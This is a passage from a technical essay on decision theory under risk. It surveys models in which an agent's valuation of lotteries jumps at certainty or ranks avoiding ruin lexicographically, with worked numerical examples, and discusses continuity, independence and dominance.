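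The trouble arises only on the boundary of the triangle, where some outcome has probability 0, but the boundary includes every sure outcome. A concave V can rise infinitely steeply as an agent leaves certainty, as entropy does, but it cannot fall infinitely steeply, because concavity would then require it to keep falling at least that steeply.

### Geometric rationality

Garrabrant's interest in concave functions comes from a view he calls geometric rationality. In the version he compares with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent has several utility functions, all with values in a fixed interval, and a probability for each. It calculates a lottery's expected utility under each function, then takes the geometric mean of the results, weighted by the probabilities. With two equally weighted functions, this is the square root of the product of the two expected utilities. An agent with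 only one utility function is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

V is concave because a geometric mean is concave in the numbers that go into it and expected utilities are linear in probabilities. An agent who maximises V may strictly prefer a lottery to every sure outcome. Suppose Atlanta has utility 4 for Alice and 1 for Bob, while Boston has 1 for Alice and 4 for Bob. The geometric mean is 2 for either city. A fair coin toss between them gives Alice and Bob an expected utility of 2.5 each, so its geometric mean is 2.5. An expected-utility maximiser cannot prefer the toss to both cities, because the toss's expected utility is the average of the two cities' utilities, which cannot exceed the larger of them.

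Garrabrant illustrates the violation of independence with a married couple that he treats as one agent. Alice would rather live in Atlanta, and Bob prefers Boston more strongly. Bob also has an 80 percent chance of a job in California, which he would like much more than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. The following utilities fit the story:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
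|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Without the job, the couple chooses Boston, which has a product of 8, over Atlanta, which has a product of 6. With an 80 percent chance of California, falling back on Atlanta gives expected utilities of 2.2 and 8.4 and a product of 18.5, while falling back on Boston gives a product of 17.6. The couple chooses Atlanta as the fallback because Bob already does so well if they get the job. Garrabrant regards this as a reasonable concern for fairness, and he thinks one person may treat their own conflicting preferences in the same way.

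The obvious objection is that someone can exploit the couple. Suppose they plan on Atlanta, the job falls through, and a stranger offers them Boston for a penny. If they compare the two cities afresh, they will pay. Garrabrant replies that they will refuse, because they still give weight to the possibility in which Bob got California and stick to their plan. This answers the objection only if they do continue to give weight to a possibility they know did not happen.

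The couple's choice also depends on where each utility scale has its zero. If we add 10 to all of Alice's utilities, her preferences over lotteries stay the same, but the product for the Boston plan becomes 105.6 and the product for the Atlanta plan 102.5, so the reversal disappears. Geometric rationality therefore needs a meaningful zero, unlike expected utility theory. Fixing the interval in advance determines the products, but someone still has to justify the choice of interval. A defender of expected utility could also treat fairness as part of the outcome, so that Atlanta after a good chance of California differs from Atlanta without one. This is the same strategy as counting regret in the zeros of B and D, and it raises the same worry that relabelling outcomes could explain any choice.

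A geometric agent can like mixtures and still show the certainty effect. Suppose it has two equally weighted utility functions, one with values 0, 3 and 4 for payoffs of 0, 3,000 and 4,000, and the other with values 50, 98 and 100. The products of the expected utilities are 294 for A and 288 for B, but 46.5 for C and 48 for D, so the agent chooses A over B but D over C. This is possible because the second function gives a payoff of 0 the value 50. If both functions gave it the value 0, replacing A and B with C and D would divide every expected utility by four, and the ranking could not change.

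## A jump in value at certainty

If V is continuous, a 99.99 percent chance of 3,000 must be worth almost as much as a sure 3,000. Some people may value the sure 3,000 much more, because any risk may worry them or force them to plan for two results instead of one, and they may care little how small the risk is. Two outcome utilities can represent such an agent, one for sure outcomes and one for all other lotteries.

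### Two outcome utilities

Let u and v be functions that both increase with the amount of money. Call a lottery risky if it has more than one possible outcome. The agent values lotteries as follows:

V(p) = v(x) if p yields x for sure;

V(p) = Σ p(x)u(x) if p is risky.

If v(x) is greater than u(x), the difference is a bonus for certainty. The agent that adds 300 to sure outcomes has u(x) = x and v(x) = x + 300. Fishburn published a version of this model in 1980, and the economist Ulrich Schmidt published another in 1998. *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* (Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker, 2004) extends it to outcomes of any kind and shows that preferences fit the model if and only if they are complete and transitive, satisfy independence whenever all the lotteries involved are risky, and meet an adapted Archimedean condition.

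Economists had long talked about a "utility of gambling", meaning a pleasure or displeasure in risk itself. The obvious model gives each comparison between a sure outcome and a gamble its own bonus or penalty, so, as Diecidue and colleagues point out, it can fit any choices, even cyclic ones. The model with u and v is much more restrictive because its bonus depends only on the sure outcome.

A small bonus for certainty is enough to produce the choices in Allais's problem. In an example from the same paper, v(x) = ln(x + 10,000) − ln(10,000), and u is 5 percent below v everywhere. A sure $1 million is then worth 4.62 and the risky alternative 4.49, so the agent takes the million. Without the bonus, the million would be worth 4.38, and the agent would take the risky alternative. When neither option is certain, the chance of $5 million is worth 0.59 and the chance of $1 million 0.48, so the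 agent takes the chance of $5 million.

Andreoni and Sprenger (2009), in *Certain and Uncertain Utility*, use power functions, with a lower power for risky lotteries. If v(x) = x^0.9 and u(x) = x^0.8, the agent again chooses A and D:

| Lottery | Function used | V |
|---|---|---|
| A | v | 1,347 |
| 99.9 percent chance of 3,000 | u | 604 |
| B | u | 609 |
| C | u | 151 |
| D | u | 152 |

### Sure amounts that no mixture matches

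Like the agent that adds 300 to sure outcomes, this agent has a real-valued V but no continuous one, and it violates solvability. For example, a sure 2,000 is worth 935, which is less than A is worth but more than any other mixture of A and a sure 0, because those mixtures are all worth less than u(3,000) = 605.

With a large enough bonus, a sure amount may have no match even among gambles on a much bigger prize. Andreoni and Sprenger consider payoffs of 0, 10 million and 50 million, and suppose that v(10) is greater than u(50). A gamble that pays 50 million with probability a and otherwise nothing is worth

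a·u(50) + (1 − a)·u(0),

which is below u(50), and so below v(10), for every a less than 1. At a = 1 the gamble becomes a sure 50 million, and its value jumps to v(50), which is above v(10). No value of a makes the agent indifferent.

The two power functions meet this condition if we count money in single units, because v(10 million) is about 2.0 million and u(50 million) is about 1.4 million. If we count in millions, v(10) is about 7.9 and u(50) is about 22.9, so the condition fails. The exponents therefore determine a preference only once the unit of money is fixed. For amounts below one unit, x^0.9 is smaller than x^0.8, so the bonus for certainty becomes a penalty.

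### Why dominance fails

If u is continuous and v(x) is greater than u(x), then u(y) is below v(x) for some y slightly greater than x. The value of any risky lottery whose prizes are all above x but no higher than y is an average of numbers that are at most u(y), so it is less than v(x). The agent therefore chooses x for sure over the lottery, although every prize in the lottery is better than x.

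With the power functions, a sure 100 has a value of 63.1. For any prize y below 100^(0.9/0.8), or about 178, u(y) is less than 63.1. The agent therefore prefers a sure 100 to any gamble on prizes below 178, such as a coin flip between 150 and 170, which has a value of 58.0. The problem grows with the stakes, and the agent prefers a sure 3,000 to every gamble on prizes below about 8,160.

Other choices of u and v do not help. Diecidue and colleagues prove that the model respects stochastic dominance only if the agent is an expected-utility maximiser, and their proof does not assume that u is continuous. If y is better than x, a lottery that gives y with a small probability and x otherwise dominates x, so it must be worth at least v(x). As the probability of y shrinks, the lottery's value falls towards u(x), so v(x) cannot exceed u(x). The same argument with an outcome worse than x shows that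 v(x) cannot be below u(x). The two functions can therefore differ only at the best or the worst possible outcome. A bonus for the best outcome never affects a choice, because the agent already prefers that outcome to any lottery that might give less. A penalty on the worst outcome never affects a choice either, so we can set both to zero.

The proof also works if the agent evaluates risky lotteries by rank-dependent utility with continuous weights, because the value of the lottery still falls to u(x). Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote in 1944 that a utility of gambling could not be formulated without contradiction in their framework. Diecidue and colleagues speculate that the two had foreseen a conflict with dominance.

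Mononen, in *Expected Utility Without Linearity*, connects the failure of dominance with the failure of continuity. Suppose two lotteries have the same list of probabilities and share a prize that has the same probability in both. An agent cancels common prizes if replacing the shared prize with another, in both lotteries, never changes their ranking. Mononen proves that an agent that cancels common prizes, has complete and transitive preferences, and prefers larger sure amounts must maximise expected utility if its preferences are fully continuous. The same holds if its preferences instead satisfy dominance and tiny shifts in all the payoffs never overturn a strict preference. The agent with u and v cancels common prizes, because the lotteries in question are always risky. For an agent that does so and meets Mononen's other conditions, full continuity already excludes the certainty effect.

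### Two repairs that give up transitivity

Choosing the sure outcome can be sensible in these cases. Diecidue and colleagues mention an agent who can collect a sure payment at once but must sign a contract to enter a gamble. The difference between v and u is then the cost of the contract, and a gamble that pays slightly more may not be better after that cost. But if the bonus comes from a feeling or a rule of thumb, people will probably ignore it when one option obviously pays more.

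One could therefore add an editing stage, in which the agent first removes any dominated option and then applies u and v to the rest. With the power functions, a sure 100 is worth 63.1. Let P be the coin flip between 150 and 170, worth 58.0, and let Q be a coin flip between 80 and 270, worth 60.7. The agent prefers the sure 100 to Q, and Q to P. But P dominates the sure 100, so the agent prefers P to the sure 100. These preferences form a cycle, so no V can represent them. The agent's choices also depend on options it does not take. Offered all three, it removes the sure 100 and chooses Q. If we then withdraw P, it switches from Q to the sure 100.

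In *A Context-Dependent Model of the Gambling Effect* (2002), Bleichrodt and Schmidt proposed a different repair. Their agent compares the two options' expected utilities, using v for both if at least one option is certain and u for both if neither is. With v(x) = √x and u(x) = x, it chooses A over B, because √3,000 exceeds 0.8 × √4,000, and D over C, because 800 exceeds 750. As long as u and v rank sure outcomes the same way, the agent never chooses a dominated option, because the dominating option has the higher expected utility under either function.

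This agent also has cyclic preferences. In Bleichrodt and Schmidt's example, P is an even chance of 100 or nothing, Q is an even chance of 81 or 9, and the third option is a sure 30:

- P is better than Q, because both are risky and the expectations of u are 50 and 45.
- Q is better than 30, because the expectation of v is 6 for Q and about 5.5 for 30.
- 30 is better than P, because the expectation of v for P is only 5.

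They prove that, when u and v rank sure outcomes the same way, the only agents of this kind with transitive preferences are expected-utility maximisers. Their model may still describe how people choose, and they cite experiments in which people's preferences show such cycles. But an agent that wants to assign a value to each option separately cannot use it.

### Rewarding a guaranteed minimum

An agent can have a jump at certainty, transitive preferences and respect for dominance if it also cares about the worst outcome of a risky lottery. Itzhak Gilboa and Jean-Yves Jaffray each proposed a model of this kind in 1988. The agent ranks lotteries with the same worst outcome by their expected utility, but a better worst outcome, or security level, can compensate for a lower expectation. Michèle Cohen added the best outcome as a third consideration in 1992. A simple example is

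V(p) = 0.1 × (lowest possible payoff) + 0.9 × (expected money).

This is the rank-dependent utility function whose weight jumps from 0.9 to 1 at certainty, so the agent chooses A and D. The function respects dominance because a dominating lottery has a higher expectation and a minimum at least as high.

The proof that ruled out a bonus for certainty does not apply here. A lottery that gives 4,000 with a small probability and 3,000 otherwise still guarantees 3,000, and its value falls smoothly to 3,000 as the chance of 4,000 disappears. A lottery that gives nothing with a small probability and 3,000 otherwise guarantees nothing, and its value approaches only 2,700 as that probability shrinks to zero. V therefore jumps only between a sure amount and lotteries that might pay less, which does not violate dominance.

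As a result, the agent's choice can depend on a prize that both lotteries give with the same probability. Suppose one lottery gives 1,000 or 4,000, each with a 25 percent chance, and another gives 2,000 or 2,900, also with a 25 percent chance each. Both give the same common prize with the remaining 50 percent chance. If the common prize is 0, both minimums are 0, and the agent chooses the first lottery for its higher expectation. If the common prize is 5,000, the minimums are 1,000 and 2,000, and the agent chooses the second.

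V also jumps at gambles that are far from certain. A coin flip between 3,000 and 4,000 is worth 3,450, and adding a one-in-a-million chance of getting nothing lowers that by about 300. If an agent gives absolute priority to the minimum payoff, rather than a weight of 0.1, no real-valued V can represent its preferences.

### Aversion to complexity

The jump can also come from a dislike of complicated lotteries. A sure outcome is the simplest lottery there is, and more possible prizes give the agent more to think about. Besides costs that vary smoothly with the probabilities, *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* studies a cost that depends only on the number n of different prizes:

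V(p) = Σ p(x)u(x) − κ(n), with κ(1) = 0.

If u(x) = x and κ(n) is 300 for every n above 1, the agent makes the same choices as the one that adds 300 to sure outcomes. If κ keeps rising with n, V also jumps whenever another prize becomes possible, because the full increase in κ is subtracted however unlikely the prize is. The economist William Neilson had gone further in 1992 and let the entire utility function vary with the number of outcomes.

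Unlike the model with u and v, a cost that keeps rising with the number of prizes also produces violations of dominance among risky lotteries. Let κ(n) be 300 times the base-2 logarithm of n, so that the cost is 300 for two prizes and about 475 for three. A coin flip between 1,000 and 2,000 is then worth 1,200. Suppose we improve it by replacing half of the chance of 2,000 with a chance of 2,100. The expectation rises by 25, but the cost rises by about 175, so the agent prefers the original coin flip.

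The paper derives this kind of V from axioms that include cancelling common prizes. Those axioms alone still allow a separate utility function, like v, for sure outcomes. One further axiom makes the bonus for certainty constant in units of u. Suppose that P and Q have the same possible prizes, that x and y are not among them, and that the agent finds P exactly as good as a sure x and Q exactly as good as a sure y. A coin toss between P and y must then be exactly as good as one between Q and x. Puri (2025), in *Simplicity and Risk*, gives another set of axioms for a cost based on the number of prizes, although *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* presents a counterexample to her theorem as stated. Fudenberg and Puri, in *Simplicity and Probability Weighting in Choice under Risk*, combine such a cost with probability weighting.

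*Complexity Aversion* (Gu and Chan, 2024) applies the idea to payoffs that depend on the state of the world. In its example, an investor thinks three states are equally likely. One plan pays 2 in every state, and another pays 1, 3 and 4 in the first, second and third states. She may choose the first plan even though the second pays 2.67 on average. If she then learns that the second state has occurred, neither plan is complicated any more, and she prefers the second plan, which pays 3.

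Dealing with complexity takes mental effort, so avoiding it is a better reason for the agent to give something up for certainty than merely liking certainty. It is harder to see why the agent should spend the full effort on a one-in-a-million prize, since it could ignore the prize.

### What goes wrong with measurement

The standard gamble is the usual way to measure the utility of an outcome. An interviewer names a sure amount and a gamble between a very good and a very bad outcome, and asks what chance of winning would make the two equally attractive. If the bad outcome has utility 0 and the good one has utility 1, that chance is the utility of the sure amount. For the agent with the power functions, no chance does this when the sure amount is 3,000 and the gamble is between 0 and 4,000. The agent prefers the sure 3,000 whenever the chance of winning is below 1, and prefers the 4,000 when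 it is exactly 1. An interviewer who records the answer as 1 would conclude that 3,000 and 4,000 have the same utility.

Suppose that 4,000 is the highest possible payoff. No risky lottery can then be worth more than u(4,000), which is 761, while every sure amount above about 1,590 has a v above 761. The agent's choices reveal how it ranks these sure amounts but nothing else about their v. Diecidue and colleagues show that this holds in general for outcomes better than all risky lotteries. Raising the top prize to 100,000 makes v(3,000) measurable. The agent is then indifferent between a sure 3,000 and a gamble with about a 13.5 percent chance of 100,000 and otherwise 0. This chance correctly measures v(3,000) on the scale of u, but an interviewer who takes it for u(3,000) gets more than twice the true figure of 6 percent.

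Asking for certainty equivalents leads to a different mistake. The agent is indifferent between a sure 737 and an even chance of 4,000 or nothing. If the interviewer assumes a single power function for sure and risky amounts, the fitted exponent is 0.41, although the agent's actual exponents are 0.8 for gambles and 0.9 for sure amounts. Andreoni and Sprenger argue that part of the extreme risk aversion in laboratory studies may be an error of this kind.

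Measuring u from risky lotteries alone avoids the problem. Bleichrodt and Schmidt recommend this for their own model, and it works here too. The agent finds a 50 percent chance of 3,000 exactly as good as a 39.7 percent chance of 4,000. Dividing 39.7 by 50 gives the correct ratio of u(3,000) to u(4,000), about 0.79. One can then measure the bonus for certainty separately, as Schmidt (2001) does in *Certainty Preference and the Arrow-Pratt Measure* with an analogue of the Arrow-Pratt measure of risk aversion.

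### Choices that depend on tiny probabilities

A one-in-a-million chance of getting nothing instead of 3,000 reduces the agent's value for the payment from 1,347 to 605. The agent would rather have a sure 1,300 than take that risk, so it would give up more than half of the payment to remove it. The risk also switches the agent's preference from A to B, and a risk a thousand times smaller would have the same effect.

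An agent can seldom know that a probability is exactly 1. The bank that promises 3,000 could fail. If the agent takes every such possibility into account, all its options are risky and it never uses v. It then maximises the expectation of u, choosing B and D, and the certainty effect disappears. The effect persists only if the agent treats some probabilities below 1 as if they were 1, and its choices then change abruptly at whatever threshold it uses. Andreoni and Sprenger suggest that the threshold may depend on the stakes, so that a probability of 0.99 might count as certain for $50 but not for $50 million. They also accept that a penalty for uncertainty that varies continuously with probability could explain the same behaviour, so it is hard to defend the literal jump as more than a convenient simplification.

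### Learning preferences from finitely many choices

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, study when an analyst can learn an agent's preferences from increasingly large but finite experiments. They show that if two agents with continuous preferences make the same choices on a dense set of lotteries, they have the same preferences everywhere. They also show that, in a suitable sequence of experiments, the preferences an analyst fits to the choices converge to the agent's own if both the true and the fitted preferences are continuous and respect dominance.

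A jump at certainty removes both guarantees. Compare the agent with the power functions to an expected-utility maximiser with u(x) = x^0.8. They rank every pair of risky lotteries the same way, and every sure outcome has risky lotteries arbitrarily close to it. But the first agent chooses A over B, and the second chooses B over A. An analyst could observe every possible choice between risky lotteries without learning anything about v.

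Including sure amounts in the experiments does not restore convergence in Chambers and colleagues' sense, because a limit in that sense cannot have jumps. Even if the analyst guessed the agent's preferences correctly every time, the limit would rank A and B as equally good, because A is better than B but nearly certain versions of A are worse than B. An analyst who already knows that the agent has separate functions u and v can do better by estimating u from risky lotteries and v from sure amounts, but the choices alone do not show that there are two functions.

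### Best options still exist

A discontinuous V may have no maximum on a menu, so that every option has a better one. An agent that rewards certainty still has a best option if u and v are continuous, v is never below u, payoffs are bounded, and the menu is closed (it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its options).

V can jump up at a limit but never down. Suppose that every lottery in a sequence is worth at least t. If the limit is risky, the later lotteries are also risky, and since expected u is continuous, the limit is worth at least t. If the limit is a sure x, the values of the risky lotteries approach u(x), and those of any sure outcomes approach v(x). Since v(x) is at least u(x), the limit is again worth at least t. V is therefore upper semi-continuous, so it has a maximum on every closed menu with bounded payoffs. For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, upper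 semi-continuity also holds for the agent that rewards a guaranteed minimum and for one whose penalty for complexity rises with the number of prizes, because every possible prize in the limit is also possible in the later lotteries of the sequence.

An agent that enjoys risk for its own sake may have no best option. Diecidue and colleagues describe a gambler with v(x) = x and u(x) = x + 1, who will bet the same small stake on both odd and even at roulette, although the two bets together can only break even or lose. Suppose this gambler can choose any probability λ of winning 3,000, from 0 to 1. When λ is strictly between 0 and 1, the gamble is worth 3,000λ + 1, so raising λ slightly is always better. But at λ = 1 the win is certain and the value drops to 3,000, which is less than the value of a 99.99 percent chance.

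## Absolute priority for certainty, where no real-valued function exists

An agent that adds 300 to sure outcomes will still gamble for an expected gain of more than 300. Some people think that no gain can justify any added risk of some disasters. Suppose a different agent would be ruined by a payoff of 0. It always prefers the lottery with the lower chance of ruin, and compares expected money only when those chances are exactly equal. No real-valued function represents this agent's preferences, even if 0, 3,000 and 4,000 are the only possible payoffs.

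### Too few numbers

For any chance of ruin d below 1, we can compare two lotteries that give 0 with probability d. Otherwise, one gives 3,000 and the other gives 4,000. The agent prefers the one with 4,000, so any V that represents its preferences must assign that lottery a higher value, which leaves an interval between the two values.

The agent ranks every lottery with a 10 percent chance of ruin above every lottery with a 20 percent chance, so the whole interval for 10 percent lies above the whole interval for 20 percent. The same is true of any two different chances, so no two intervals overlap. Each interval contains a rational number, so V would match every chance of ruin with a different rational number. But the rational numbers are countable and the numbers between 0 and 1 are not, so V cannot exist. The argument does not assume that V is continuous, so it rules out discontinuous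 functions too.

Debreu's theorem does not apply because the ranking is not continuous. His proof fails at the first step because, if d is irrational, no lottery with rational probabilities has a chance of ruin of exactly d, so none ranks between the two lotteries for d. The argument needs three outcomes, because if ruin and 3,000 were the only possibilities, the negative of the chance of ruin would be a continuous V.

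An expected-utility maximiser can imitate the ruin-averse agent on any finite list of lotteries. Suppose all probabilities are whole percentages, and let u(0) = −100,000, u(3,000) = 3,000 and u(4,000) = 4,000. Cutting the chance of ruin by one percentage point then reduces the expected penalty by 1,000, which exceeds any resulting loss in expected money. If probabilities come in steps of one in a million, a penalty of 1 billion for ruin is enough. As the steps shrink towards zero, the penalty must grow without limit. Finitely many choices therefore cannot show that an agent gives avoiding ruin absolute priority rather than a very large weight.

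### Ranking by the worst possible outcome

The agent that ranks lotteries by their guaranteed minimum, and uses expected money to break ties, also has lexicographic preferences. If 0, 3,000 and 4,000 are the only payoffs, however, it has a V:

V(p) = lowest possible payoff + expected money.

Lotteries that might pay 0 have values below 4,000. Those that guarantee 3,000 but not 4,000 have values from 6,000 up to 7,000, and a sure 4,000 has a value of 8,000. A is worth 6,000, B 3,200, C 750 and D 800. This V jumps at certainty, because a 99.99 percent chance of 3,000 is worth only about 3,000. As with the bonus of 300, every other V that represents these preferences also jumps.

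Here V needs one interval for each possible minimum, and three outcomes give only three. Payoffs in whole cents up to some limit would still give finitely many. If payoffs can be any amount of money, there are uncountably many minimums, and the argument about rational numbers rules out V again. The ruin-averse agent has uncountably many levels even with finitely many outcomes, because its first criterion is a probability.

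The two agents also differ over C and D. Both lotteries have a guaranteed minimum of 0, so the agent that looks at the minimum takes D because its expected payoff is higher. The ruin-averse agent takes C, which has a 75 percent chance of ruin, compared with 80 percent for D. It therefore chooses A and C, as some expected-utility maximisers do, and shows no certainty effect.

### Independence without continuity

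The ruin-averse agent satisfies independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change their ranking. If the third lottery has weight 1 − λ, with 0 < λ < 1, the difference between the two chances of ruin is multiplied by λ and keeps its sign. If the chances were equal, they stay equal, and the difference in expected money is also multiplied by λ and keeps its sign.

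The agent's preferences are also complete and transitive, so solvability is the only von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom left for them to violate. A sure 3,000 ranks between a sure 4,000 and a sure 0, but no mixture of 4,000 and 0 is as good as a sure 3,000, because every mixture with some chance of 0 is worse and a sure 4,000 is better. The Archimedean condition and full continuity fail for the same reason.

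Von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered such preferences, according to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025). Melvin Hausner worked out the theory in 1954. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states his theorem that preferences are complete, transitive and satisfy independence if and only if the agent maximises the expectation of a vector (a list) of utilities, comparing vectors lexicographically, by the first entry in which they differ. A vector with one entry gives ordinary expected utility. Blume et al., in *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty*, describe the calculation as taking expectations under a hierarchy of utility functions.

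For the ruin-averse agent, a payoff of 0 has the vector (−1, 0), and any other payoff x has the vector (0, x). The averages are:

| Lottery | Expected vector |
|---|---|
| A | (0, 3,000) |
| B | (−0.2, 3,200) |
| C | (−0.75, 750) |
| D | (−0.8, 800) |

When there are three outcomes, we can see geometrically why vectors are enough. The change from one lottery to another can be drawn as an arrow in the triangle of lotteries. By independence, whether the change is an improvement depends only on the arrow's direction. Two successive improvements are together an improvement, and reversing an improvement makes things worse. If the agent is indifferent to moving along some line, but not to every change, the improvements are all the arrows that point to one side of that line. The agent is then an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, as Bauch's theorem also implies. If the agent is never indifferent,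 the improvements are the arrows that point to one side of some line, together with those that point in one of the two directions along it. The distance from the line gives the first utility, and the position along it gives the second. For the ruin-averse agent, the line is parallel to the edge between 3,000 and 4,000.

Each further outcome allows at most one more level in the hierarchy. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives the hierarchy by sorting the intervals between lotteries into classes. Here the interval from 3,000 to 4,000 belongs to a lower class than the interval from 0 to 3,000.

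One can also keep a single number for each lottery by using a larger number system. Let ω be a number greater than every real number, and let

V(p) = expected money − ω × chance of ruin.

Rizza (2015) proves that extensions of the real numbers can represent the lexicographic ordering of the plane and certain other orderings that no real-valued function can represent. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* covers agents whose preferences are continuous within one convex set of lotteries and incommensurable outside it. Its theorem for complete preferences follows directly from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The ruin-averse agent's preferences are continuous in this limited sense among lotteries with no chance of ruin.

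### When ties almost never happen

In practice, two options hardly ever have exactly the same chance of ruin, and the agent considers expected money only when they do. If one option has a 10 percent chance of ruin and the other has a 10.0000001 percent chance, the agent takes the first, even if the second pays 4 billion instead of 4,000. The continuous function −(chance of ruin) therefore predicts the agent's choice between almost every pair of options, even though no V represents all of its preferences.

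One might let the agent treat small differences in risk as ties, but this can make its preferences cyclic. Suppose that it ignores differences below half a percentage point, and consider three lotteries:

- 3,000 for sure.
- 3,500 with a 0.4 percent chance of ruin.
- 4,000 with a 0.8 percent chance of ruin.

The agent prefers 3,500 to 3,000, and 4,000 to 3,500, because it ignores the extra risk in each case. But it prefers the sure 3,000 to the 4,000, because the difference in risk between those two is too large to ignore.

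Rounding every chance of ruin to a whole percentage avoids the cycle. The agent then has a V, such as expected money minus 5,000 for each rounded percentage point, as long as no payoff exceeds 4,000. But the agent now violates independence. It prefers a sure 3,000 to a gamble with a 2 percent chance of ruin that otherwise pays 4,000. If we mix one part of each option with nine parts of a sure 3,000, the risk falls to 0.2 percent, which the agent rounds to zero, so it prefers the mixture containing the gamble. The agent's choices also change abruptly at 0.5 percent, only because of the rounding.

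Uncertainty about everything makes the ruin-averse agent care almost only about safety, but it has the opposite effect on the agent that ranks lotteries by their guaranteed minimum. If that agent never assigns probability 1 to anything, every guaranteed minimum is 0 and it ranks lotteries only by expected money. Its certainty effect then disappears, as it does for the agent with a separate utility for sure outcomes.

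### Confining the break to extreme cases

Refusing to take any risk of ruin for one extra dollar seems more reasonable than refusing every trade between risk and gain. The philosopher Larry Temkin considered a series of incomes that starts above $1 million a year and falls one dollar at a time to zero. At each step, a large enough chance of gaining a dollar seems to make up for the risk of losing one. Temkin called this continuity for easy cases. Yet for someone with an income of nearly $1 million, no chance of another dollar seems worth any risk of having no income.

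Temkin argued in 2001 that these judgements conflict if preferences are transitive and one may always replace a prize in a lottery with an equally good one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, found that his proof is flawed because it assumes that the value of a lottery is its expected utility, which already implies continuity in every case. They also gave a proof that works. Consider payoffs of 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, and suppose for simplicity that the agent finds each of the three middle payoffs exactly as good as a coin flip between its neighbours.

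1. 3,000 is as good as a coin flip between 4,000 and 2,000.
2. Replace the 2,000 with an equally good coin flip between 3,000 and 1,000.
3. Replace that 1,000 with an equally good coin flip between 2,000 and 0.

By transitivity, a sure 3,000 is as good as a lottery that gives 4,000 with probability 1/2, 3,000 with probability 1/4, 2,000 with probability 1/8 and 0 with probability 1/8. The agent thus accepts a 1/8 chance of getting nothing for a gain of at most 1,000. The same argument works for any number of steps and any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

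This lottery still contains intermediate payoffs. Jensen showed in 2012 that continuity for neighbouring outcomes, together with independence and transitivity, implies the full continuity axiom, as Stefánsson reports in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*. After the second step, 3,000 is as good as a lottery that gives 4,000 with probability 1/2, 3,000 with probability 1/4 and 1,000 with probability 1/4. Independence lets us cancel the 1/4 chance of 3,000 that both sides share, so 3,000 must be as good as a 2/3 chance of 4,000 and a 1/3 chance of 1,000. Further replacements and cancellations make it as good as a 3/4 chance of 4,000 and a 1/4 chance of nothing.

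Hausner's theorem leads to the same conclusion from the other direction. Suppose an agent satisfies independence but refuses any risk of the worst outcome in exchange for moving from the second-best outcome to the best. The best two outcomes must then have the same first utility, and the worst must have a lower one. Easy-case continuity fails at the first step down the ranking where the first utility drops. For the ruin-averse agent, that step is between incomes of $1 and $0. If the boundary were at $20,000 instead, the agent would never accept any added risk of earning $19,999, however much it might gain above the boundary.

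Arrhenius and Rabinowicz nevertheless suspect that continuity for easy cases is the mistaken premise. They compare the series of incomes to the paradox of the heap, in which each step looks harmless but many steps together lead to an absurd conclusion. They also argue that it is not irrational to refuse a tiny risk of disaster, even though we do cross busy roads to pick up a bargain. One objection is that someone who refuses a million such bargains may forgo a fortune to avoid a total risk that is still minute. They answer that a single refusal can be reasonable even if a policy of refusing would not be. The ruin-averse agent cannot give that answer, because its ranking would also reject the million bargains as a package.

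### The argument without independence

An agent that chooses A and D already rejects independence, so it can also reject Jensen's argument. Stefánsson, who thinks there are good reasons to reject independence, replaces it with a principle he calls downward trade-off. He considers agents that, when there is no risk, want to maximise something continuous, such as lifetime income. Under this principle, if the bad outcome of a two-outcome gamble becomes one step worse, some other chance of the good outcome, still below 1, makes the new gamble exactly as good as the old one.

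The rank-dependent agent with w(p) = p/(2 − p) and linear u shows how the argument works. It finds a sure 3,000 as good as a 67 percent chance of 4,000 with 2,000 otherwise. To keep the gamble equally good, the chance of 4,000 must rise to 80 percent if we lower the 2,000 to 1,000, and to about 86 percent if we lower it to nothing. By transitivity, a sure 3,000 is as good as this last gamble, although the agent strongly favours certainty and violates independence.

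Continuity for neighbouring outcomes and downward trade-off imply that the agent would give up any outcome for some gamble between the next better outcome and the worst. To get the full continuity axiom, Stefánsson adds upward trade-off, the condition that if the good outcome in a gamble becomes one step better, some change in its probability keeps the gamble equally good.

An agent that rewards a guaranteed minimum denies downward trade-off, although Stefánsson finds it hard to see how the agents he has in mind could do so. Suppose the agent values a gamble at 0.1 times its lowest possible payoff plus 0.9 times its expected payoff in money, and that payoffs come in steps of 100. The agent satisfies continuity for neighbouring outcomes. For example, it finds 3,900 as good as a gamble with about a 56 percent chance of 4,000 and 3,800 otherwise. But it values every gamble between 4,000 and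 0 at less than 3,600, so it prefers a sure 3,900 to all of them.

It violates downward trade-off because lowering the worst payoff by 100 reduces a gamble's value by at least 10, however unlikely that payoff is. A gamble with a 99.9 percent chance of 4,000 and 1,000 otherwise is worth about 3,697. If the worst payoff is 900 instead, the gamble is worth less than 3,690 unless 4,000 is certain, so no smaller increase in the chance of 4,000 can make up for the change.

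More generally, this agent refuses to risk a sure amount, however unlikely the loss, when the possible loss is at least nine times the possible gain. With a weight of one in a million on the minimum, it would refuse only when the loss was at least 999,999 times the gain. A small weight can therefore confine the break to extreme cases while keeping preferences transitive, V real-valued and dominance respected. The agent still gives up independence and downward trade-off, and some tiny probabilities still matter to it far more than others of the same size.

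Stefánsson's own solution marks off a set of outcomes as catastrophic. Continuity for neighbouring outcomes and downward trade-off then apply only when the worst outcome involved is not a catastrophe. For gambles that risk a catastrophe, he proposes distance continuity. Under this condition, an agent finds an acceptable outcome as good as some gamble between a better outcome and a catastrophe if and only if the better outcome is far enough above the acceptable one.

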